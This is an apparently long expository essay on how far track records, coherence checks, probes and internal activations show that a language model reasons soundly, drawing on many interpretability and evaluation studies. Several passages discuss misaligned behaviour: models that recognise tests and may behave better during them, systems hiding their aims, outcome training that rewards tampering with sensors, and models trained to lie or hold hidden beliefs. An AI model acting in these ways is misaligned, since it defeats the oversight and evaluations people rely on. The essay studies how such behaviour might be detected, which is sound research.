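Durán does not think that accurate results are enough to establish reliability. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, which reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. He argues that developers can produce high accuracy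 through their choice of data and settings, and that Ptolemy's mistaken model of the planets also predicted well. He therefore wants further evidence, such as sound technical methods and scrutiny by other scientists. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) likewise treated a history of successes and failures as only one of four sources of reliability for computer simulations.

These additions make the theory more plausible, but they make it depend on reasons again. Durán rejects the face classifier partly because facial features are a bad reason to call somebody a criminal. Someone who relied only on results would have to test the classifier on photographs from other sources, and Durán doubts that it would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set.

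### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for judging an AI system by its results is strongest when its answers can be checked easily and conclusively. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement means what people intended, the theorem holds even if the system that wrote the proof was guessing. Nobody has to predict whether the system's next proof will be right, because Lean can check that one too.

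Lean checks a formal proof, but not the explanation in ordinary language that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A reader who took that proof as support for the original argument would be wrong.

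Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

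The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. A reliabilist would reply that trusting a reliable authority is a good way to know something.

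A list of successes can mislead when nobody has checked every answer. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the number of manuscripts does not give a success rate. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawals do not give an error rate either, because independent mathematicians had barely begun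 to review the rest.

### The 2026 dispute over whether reasons matter

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than about why models can do it. He said the aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up science. In May 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A 2025 paper from Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on surprisingly simple puzzles, but Bubeck dismissed this finding as the result of a training quirk that newer models do not have.

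He also said that the model reasons as a human would, but a correct proof is not enough to establish a claim about the model's process. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, which is weak evidence of how the model reached the proof.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts that the models produce impressive results, but says the text they write before an answer need not mean anything. His laboratory replaced the correct reasoning text for a formal task with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model performed no worse. When they trained a model only on correct reasoning text, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. He compares the text to words that people mumble to jog their memory, and suspects that the models do something between matching patterns and reasoning. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, his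 group argues that calling such text "reasoning traces" or "thoughts" is dangerous because it suggests that the text shows users the model's thinking.

If Kambhampati is right, an examiner should put more weight on results than on the chain of thought. But he doesn't think results are enough on their own. He told Quanta Magazine that science has to establish what a system cannot do as well as what it can, and a collection of solved problems is a poor guide to that.

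Melanie Mitchell sees merit in both positions. She cites AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out but that seem to work. But she also wants a system to have "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust it even when they cannot verify its answers. Her research found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts.

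All three accept that the models often produce valuable correct answers, but they disagree about what those answers justify people in expecting next. The reasons behind a predicted structure matter less when a biologist can test each prediction in a laboratory than when the biologist has to act on a prediction that nobody will test.

### Using systems that nobody fully understands

Someone has to decide whether a hospital or a bank may use an AI system before researchers can explain how it works. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining the system's internals should not be the deciding condition. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

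The paper proposes six conditions for a particular use of an AI system. Its scope must be defined, and someone must be able to check its outputs independently. Someone must also monitor it after release and answer for its mistakes. People affected by it must be able to appeal, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing it. Each condition scores 1 if met and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A system that meets five conditions therefore scores 0, even though its average is 0.83, because good test results, for example, do not make up for having no way to appeal.

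The outputs can be checked by formal methods such as Lean, by observation as in a clinical trial, or by institutions such as courts. Under the proposal, the system may not act on its own on a task for which none of these checks is available. This substantial restriction prevents reliance on results that nobody can assess.

There are two good reasons to judge uses rather than whole models. First, models' abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, consultants using AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex management problem they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Second, understanding a model may not be enough to fix it. In one clinical study, researchers could find information about hazards in a model's activations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it.

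Real institutions often fail to meet these conditions. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 approved medical AI devices had a prospective study planned for after release. They also concede that internal evidence may be necessary to detect a system that is hiding its aims. Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish test transcripts from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in real use.

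### Judging the output and judging the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by checking its claims, while someone who can't follow the physics can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob could hardly have invented such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

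Researchers can evaluate a system's process without looking inside it. Suppose they can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, they have some evidence that its ability will carry over to level 3. Carlsmith thinks this kind of behavioural research can be extremely powerful even without much transparency, provided the system is not deliberately distorting the evidence.

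The method works only if whatever enabled the system to progress from level 1 to level 2 will also enable it to reach level 3. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the network that learned to rely on coloured squares slightly outscored the sound one as long as the colours matched the digits. Testing it on harder digits might not have revealed the fault if the colours still matched, but randomising the colours did. Behavioural tests can therefore distinguish sound methods from unsound ones, but only if they include cases where the methods would give different answers.

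A surgeon's intentions are also easier to trust than an AI system's. Carlsmith observes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

### How much a track record proves

Suppose a system answers 300 independent test questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0099, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A system with that rate would make nearly 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 uses. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

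The trials must also be independent. If the 300 questions are really 30 questions, each worded in ten ways, and the system gets all ten wordings of a question right or wrong together, there are only 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 9.5%.

Even with 300 independent trials, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. It also covers only wrong answers, so it would be the same if all 300 correct answers had come from a shortcut that worked on every question.

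A track record is good evidence for a task that people repeat many times under stable conditions and can check easily. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Monitoring after release can add millions of trials, but it reveals a failure only after it has happened, which may be too late if the failure is catastrophic.

Some tasks offer almost no track record. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, gives long-range forecasts, government policy and theoretical research as examples. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They could not launch hundreds of copies and count how many unfolded correctly. Ought also warns that training a system on measured results gives it an incentive to make the measurements look good, for instance by tampering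 with a sensor.

Like Bowkis and colleagues, Ought favours dividing such tasks into steps that people can judge separately. A literature review on iron supplements, for example, would include checking whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resembled the reader. Someone who thinks results are enough could accept this where each step has a checkable answer, but if the overall outcome is unknown, people still have to judge the reasoning that combines the steps.

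## Does coherence single out truth and sound reasoning?

Judging a system's reasoning takes time and expertise, so a check that needs neither an answer key nor an expert would be very useful. Coherence could be such a check if unsound methods usually produced contradictions, but some unsound methods produce none.

The pupil who strikes out shared digits turns 13/34 into 1/4. Doubling the top and bottom gives the equal fraction 26/68. Striking out the sixes turns that into 2/8, which is also 1/4. The pupil gives equal answers for equal fractions, as logic requires, but both answers are wrong, because the true value is about 0.38. An examiner can still expose the mistake with a different comparison. If 13/34 were equal to 1/4, four times 13 would be 34, and the pupil knows that it is 52.

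### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the rule

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to assign confident probabilities that sum to one to the "Yes" and "No" answers to a question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about which probes can meet this requirement.

The first theorem covers any yes-or-no feature of the questions, for example whether a question contains the letter *k*. Let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability *h* and the "No" text the probability 1 − *h*. Its loss on each question is

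[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = [*h* − *h*]² + 0² = 0

The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. So the probe answers "Yes" whenever the question contains a *k*, and its probabilities are perfectly coherent.

The second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. It uses a corrected loss because the original slightly favours low probabilities. The corrected version takes the smallest of the two probabilities and their complements before squaring. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". Replacing each number with its complement gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. In both cases the sum differs from one by 0.1 and the probability closest to 0 or 1 is 0.1 away from it, so the loss is 0.1² + 0.1²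 = 0.02. We can reverse the answers to any subset of the questions in this way, so for every possible pattern of answers there is a probe with the same loss as the original probe.

The theorems apply to sound reasoning as well as truth. Whether the model reasoned soundly about a question is a yes-or-no feature, so a probe for it could have zero loss. But the loss gives no reason to prefer that probe to the probe for the letter *k*.

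This result has an important limit, because a probe of the usual kind can detect only features that the model represents in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove that arbitrary probes exist, not that training will find them. Burns and colleagues could still be right that truth is the feature training usually finds.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by adding distractions to the prompts for three language models, Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting weights.

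In one experiment, the task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, the probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. Many of the 50 probes instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly.

This is surprising because both texts in a contrast pair end with the same extra word, so the difference between them should not reveal that word. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest an explanation. A model may represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana", as separate features, and subtracting the average activation over all the prompts does not fully remove these features.

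In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been further trained to follow instructions, showed a similar effect only when the researchers repeated the opinion several times.

In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. According to the examples in the prompt, she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the Chinchilla probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts but were fairly accurate on other topics.

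The probes weren't tracking the sentiment of the review, but they hadn't necessarily found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the experiment with the stated opinion, the probes might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Later results were weaker. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the stated-opinion experiment with Mistral-7B, only a few probes tracked Alice's opinion, though most still did no better than chance on the reviews. They could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried. The experiments therefore show that these probes can track prominent distractions, but not how often they do so with ordinary prompts.

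Farquhar and colleagues also compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Principal component analysis ignores whether probabilities sum to one, yet it gave similar answers. They cite Scott Emmons's calculation that it was about 97–98% as effective in the original experiments. Most of the success of contrast-consistent search may therefore come from comparing paired texts rather than from the coherence rule, in which case the published accuracies are weak evidence that coherence leads to truth.

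### Negated sentences

The texts in those experiments were mostly long prompts with an answer at the end. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) used simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These pairs are closer to the original idea, and the results were poor.

They first tested probes trained on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled statements. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of those facts. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. Herrmann and Levinstein later summarised this as a fall from over 80% to 40–60%.

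A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, because it would misjudge the negation of every fact it had judged correctly. The probes therefore responded to negation, but not reliably. They were trained on labels, so their failure is not evidence against training by coherence. A coherence check would have helped to reveal the failure.

Contrast-consistent search failed in the opposite way, since it was coherent but not accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of plain and negated statements, with about half of each kind true. The table gives results for three of the model's 60 layers.

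| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average probability, plain statements | Average probability, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

In two of the layers, the probe had learned to classify plain statements as true and negated ones as false. The probabilities for a statement and its negation therefore sum to almost exactly one, regardless of which is true. The researchers had subtracted averages to hide the negation, but the probe still detected it. They think a better way of hiding it probably exists, but doubt that it would solve the underlying problem.

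### A consistent model of what people believe

Better data can remove a distraction such as "Banana" or "not", but an alternative that resembles truth is much harder to remove. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu warned in their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a system trained to answer people's questions might learn to predict what a person would believe instead of reporting what it knows.

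In the earlier example of the diamond in the vault, people who see only the camera images train the system to answer questions about the diamond. If a thief later tampers with the camera, the system may have detected that the diamond is gone but still answer that it is safe, because a person watching the images would think so. It can also answer that nobody has entered the vault and that the diamond is not a fake. These answers are coherent because they all describe what a fooled person would believe, and false beliefs can be consistent with one another.

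Stricter logical requirements eliminate some rivals to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed" as one property a probe might track instead. If few people accept a true statement, neither the statement nor its negation has this property, because the statement isn't commonly believed and the negation isn't true. A probe for the property would therefore break the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. But a probe for what one coherent person believes would obey the rule wherever that person has a definite opinion.

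Burns has suggested that a model will contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that the list could be long because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. The AI Security Institute's *Interpretability* agenda still lists, among its open problems, whether probes find what a model believes or what it believes a user believes.

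Checking a system's reasons is still difficult when no one has been fooled. If the camera is working, a system that reports its own knowledge and one that imitates the viewer will both correctly answer that the diamond is safe.

### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have long argued about whether coherence is a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines the coherence theory of justification as the view that a person is justified in holding a belief if it coheres with their other beliefs. This does not imply that coherence makes a belief true, so critics ask why coherent beliefs should be more likely to be true. Olsson's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how probability theory has made this question more precise.

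Agreement between witnesses is the standard test case. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two witnesses are each right about it 70% of the time. If the witnesses are independent, both will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the second witness only repeats what the first says, they always agree, and the probability stays at 70%.

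Two readings are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one gives us no further information about the other. Two accurate witnesses usually agree because both saw the same event, but this agreement does not make them dependent. They are dependent if one heard the other's story, or if the same poor light misled them both.

Partial copying quickly reduces the value of agreement. If the second reading is independent half the time and copies the first otherwise, agreement raises the probability to only about 75%.

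The number of possible answers also matters. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives an example with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each of two independent witnesses names the culprit 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If both name Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 98%, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same innocent person. If the witnesses are guessing, however, the probability stays at 10%, so agreement strengthens the case only when each witness's report is already some evidence on its own.

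Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports deserves more confidence, even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. That confidence also depends on how probable the reports were to begin with, and no single ranking by coherence captures everything it depends on.

The layers of a language model are far from independent, because they all read from and add to one shared stream of activations. In the 32-layer example above, 24 of the 31 earlier layers match the final answer, so with the final layer included, 25 readings support the answer and seven oppose it. If these were independent readings of a true-or-false question, each 70% reliable, the odds in favour of the answer would be more than four million to one. Yet weighting votes by layer agreement improved accuracy only slightly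 in Xie and colleagues' tests.

An examiner may still learn something from agreement between layers, for instance that the model reached its answer early. But to treat the agreement as independent confirmation, the examiner would need reason to think that the layers' answers did not all come from the same source.

### An eye chart read consistently and wrongly

A study of eye charts shows how much consistency and accuracy can differ in current commercial systems. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat interfaces. Six charts each had 61 copies of the letter E, facing left, right, up or down. On four of these charts, every E faced the same way.

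The researchers measured self-consistency on these four charts as the share of trials in which a model reported the same direction for every E. In its fast mode, Gemini was self-consistent in 96% of trials but only 43.0% accurate across the charts, and it got none of the upward-facing Es right. Claude, also in fast mode, was self-consistent in 100% of trials and also got none of the upward-facing Es right, usually reporting that they faced down.

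These systems' answers to 61 identical letters are not independent, because a model can choose one direction for the whole chart and repeat it. A mistake about the chart then produces perfect agreement. The study measured agreement between outputs, not internal states, but copying weakens both kinds of evidence in the same way.

The charts also suggest how a model can be right for a doubtful reason. Every model did well on the chart of right-facing Es. But when Gemini's fast mode got an E wrong, it most often said "right", so some of its correct answers on the right-facing chart may have come from a habit of saying "right". Self-consistency would not reveal this, because the model would keep answering "right" on that chart whether it read the Es or followed the habit.

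Comparing different models worked much better. Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer for each E across all models, modes and operators, and measured how often each model agreed with it. The agreement rate correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.998). The models had different biases, with Claude's errors tending towards "down" and Grok's and Gemini's towards "right". But the correlation is based on only eight combinations of model and mode, and each model's answers also counted towards the consensus. If most of the models had shared a bias, the consensus would have been wrong too.

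### Adding stricter rules

Supporters of coherence can reply that a rule about "Yes" and "No" is too weak, and that a system with a false belief will eventually contradict itself if the examiner checks enough logical relations. With 13/34, for example, a check using multiplication exposed an error that the check using equal fractions had missed.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes on a more demanding relation, the support one statement gives another. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should make "The children are wet" more probable. An unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should leave the probability about the same.

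Schouten and colleagues measured errors relative to the effect of the relevant premise. In a hypothetical example, the relevant premise raises a probe's reading from 0.5 to 0.8 and an irrelevant one raises it to 0.65. The error is 0.5 because the irrelevant premise has half the effect. In tests on Llama 2 and OLMo models, the probes' readings generally responded to premises, but irrelevant context often changed them as well. When the researchers altered the internal state for a premise along the direction a probe had found, the reading for the conclusion also changed. This suggests that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences, which is better evidence about reasoning than negation alone can provide.

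The experiments also showed that coherence doesn't always have one correct standard. When a prompt describes a premise as incorrect, a model can coherently either treat the premise as false or rely on its own opinion of it. Schouten and colleagues measured departures from both policies, and no probe that responds to premises can score perfectly on both measures. An examiner therefore has to decide which policy the model should follow.

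More consistency rules help exclude rivals to truth that are themselves incoherent. If a model imitates people who hold contradictory beliefs, enough questions may reveal the contradictions. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer rules to exclude trivial distractions such as random words, but not the beliefs of a coherent person the model can simulate. Later work has not settled the matter. Internal coherence maximisation improved on contrast-consistent search in 2025, but the methods Canavan and colleagues tried in 2026 were unreliable on harder datasets.

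### Removing distractions and adding labels

If a probe tends to pick up prominent features, researchers can try to remove those features first. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel whatever differs between the "Yes" and "No" texts, including truth, and leave what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then group pairs with similar averages. Within each group, they subtract the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation, instead of using means over the whole dataset.

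With Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% on reviews with random words, and from 56% to 77% on reviews with Alice's opinion. Probes trained on correct labels scored 94% and 85%, respectively. But the method made almost no difference when the prompt asked for the answers a careful Professor Smith would give. Laurito and colleagues say that it does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates. This makes sense, because a simulated person's belief that "Yes" is correct changes between the two texts just as truth does, so it cancels out in the group averages and the grouping can't remove it.

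A few correct labels can eliminate many rivals. A feature unrelated to truth has a one-in-two chance of matching each label, so only about one in 1,000 such features would match ten labels, and about one in a million would match 20. Using labels to exclude the letter *k* is much easier than inventing new rules of logic. But a feature for what a competent person believes will match every label that such a person can supply. The labels must also cover the kinds of sentence on which the examiner will use the probe, as the failures with negation showed.

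Later probes did better on simple statements. *Truth is universal*, a response to the earlier failures on negated sentences, reports a classifier that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Lies are harder to detect in models trained to lie. *Did you lie?* tested detectors on 31 models prompted to lie and found that they worked better on more capable models. The study also trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers verified by reading the models' chains of thought. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on the prompted ones. A judge reading the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although AISI notes that this is partly because the researchers had also used chains of thought to verify the beliefs.

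So labels help most where people already know the answers and the model isn't hiding anything. Coherence was originally appealing because it might work in other cases.

### Incoherence as a sign of error

Coherence may be more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If a system confidently accepts both a statement and its negation, at least one of those judgements must be wrong. But a system that accepts only one of them may still have accepted the false one.

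As an invented example, suppose 30% of a system's correct answers come from unsound reasoning, and a coherence check flags 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 correct answers, it flags 120 with unsound reasoning and 35 with sound reasoning, so a flag raises the probability of unsound reasoning from 30% to about 77%. Of the 845 answers that pass, 180 come from unsound reasoning, so a pass lowers that probability only to about 21%.

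How useful this is depends on how often unsound reasoning produces incoherence, and the results so far are discouraging. Almost every fast-mode trial on the eye charts was self-consistent, so a check for inconsistency would have missed most of the errors. The rephrasing detector in Johnston and colleagues' experiment also failed to find the bad method behind correct answers. Those checks tested only whether answers stayed the same, so a wider set of logical comparisons might catch more.

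An examiner also has to find the source of an inconsistency. When an irrelevant sentence changes a probe's reading, the model's judgement may have changed, or the probe may have been measuring something other than judgement. Even if the model does contradict itself, the contradiction does not show which belief is wrong. A pupil might divide correctly to turn 16/64 into 1/4 and then carelessly say that 32/128 is 1/3. The answers conflict, but the reasoning behind the first is sound.

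## Do internal signals track the reasoning or only the answer?

A contradiction shows that something is wrong. When the answer is correct and nothing conflicts with it, an examiner needs other evidence of how the system reached it. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the system's activations and have found many signals that predict whether an answer is right. But a signal that tracks only the answer would be the same whether a pupil reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by 16 or by striking out the sixes.

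The tests of layer agreement and attribution graphs compared right answers or steps with wrong ones, so they don't show whether a signal tracks the reasoning or only the answer. Researchers need to test cases where bad reasoning ends in a right answer.

### Bad arguments for right answers

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* has the most direct test. It takes maths problems with valid worked solutions and damages the reasoning without changing the answer. It shuffles the steps, deletes an essential step, removes a fact from the question that the solution needs, or has a language model write a circular argument that merely asserts the answer. The paper compares the resulting 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers to 861 valid solutions and 861 in which both the reasoning and the answer are wrong.

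Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that flawed solutions should lose marks even when their answers were right. Every model gave full marks to at least 90% of the valid solutions and to fewer than 3% of those with wrong answers. But OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers, GPT-5 to 48.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, accepted 16.6%. A group of 195 people accepted about a quarter, though they graded only school problems, while the models also graded harder ones.

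Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then says he rode 25 miles between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the student must have used the 15. Many teachers would do the same, and the people in the study did little better than chance at catching missing steps. The circular arguments are a clearer case of bad reasoning, and the models caught most of them.

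The researchers then trained probes on four open-weight models. They recorded the activation at the end of each solution, before the model began to assess it. The training examples were valid solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, the best probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%, meaning it classified most of them as valid.

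The training data explains that result. The model's verdict was correct in every training example, so a probe could do well by predicting the verdict and ignoring the reasoning. The verdict was wrong about the reasoning only for the solutions that fooled the model, and there the probe's prediction mostly matched the verdict. The researchers also applied probes while the model wrote its assessment, and the results fit this explanation. For the solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B, the probability of "valid" started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the model gave its verdict.

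Expanding the training data to include the solutions that fooled the model did not help overall, and the researchers conclude that a linear probe cannot separate these solutions from valid ones. Their results for each type of flaw complicate that conclusion. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that each model rejected and the percentage that a probe trained on all the groups identified as invalid.

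| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model | GPT-oss-20B: probe | Qwen3-235B: model | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 56.9 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

GPT-oss-20B accepted about 77 of every 100 shuffled solutions. If the probe was tested on similar samples, it must have caught at least 61 of those 77. The activations therefore contained information about one kind of bad reasoning that the model's verdict did not reflect. But shuffled steps are visible in the text, and the probe had been trained on the same kind of flaw. The figures also cover only flawed solutions, so they don't show how often the probe would reject a valid one.

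The researchers also tested whether the right answer was causing models to accept bad reasoning. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, raised the final number by one, and recorded the model's activations at the answer. They then ran the model on the original solution and replaced its activations at the answer with the recorded ones. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect", depending on the model. The answer therefore influences the verdict, but a good grader would also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so the change doesn't show that the model had started to notice the flaws. In one example, the model rejects the altered solution because a coefficient is wrong and still doesn't notice that the argument is empty.

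Models trained to check steps had similar trouble. One, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. The researchers suspect the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can recover from a bad step, so the step gets labeled as correct.

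In all of these tests, a model grades somebody else's work. They show that both the model and a probe on its activations can miss bad reasoning when the answer is right. But a model that grades badly might still reason soundly when it solves a problem itself.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

A different worry is that a model may have settled on its answer before writing any of its chain of thought. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ended their prompts with "Let's think step by step:" and looked for the answer in the activation at the colon, just before the model starts writing.

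Their probe needs very little calculation. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no", which gave a direction *w*. The more closely a new activation points along *w*, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The probe predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The experiments tested five small models on four tasks. Each task was to determine one thing: whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a social action was acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, or whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The table gives averages over the five models.

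| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUROC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Social judgement | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out answers to logic questions while writing and settle most other answers beforehand. The averages support this only roughly. Writing helped almost as much with sport as with logic, yet the probe could predict most of the sport answers in advance. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, but its answers were also the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUROC, 0.688. So when an early probe predicts poorly, the model may sometimes be partly guessing rather than computing the answer as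 it writes.

The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms changed, even though the models did not need the text for that task.

To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi now wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion. But random changes of the same size also reversed up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. Steering along *w* was consistently more effective than random changes, most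 clearly in the two largest models. In a reasoning model they also tested, neither had much effect.

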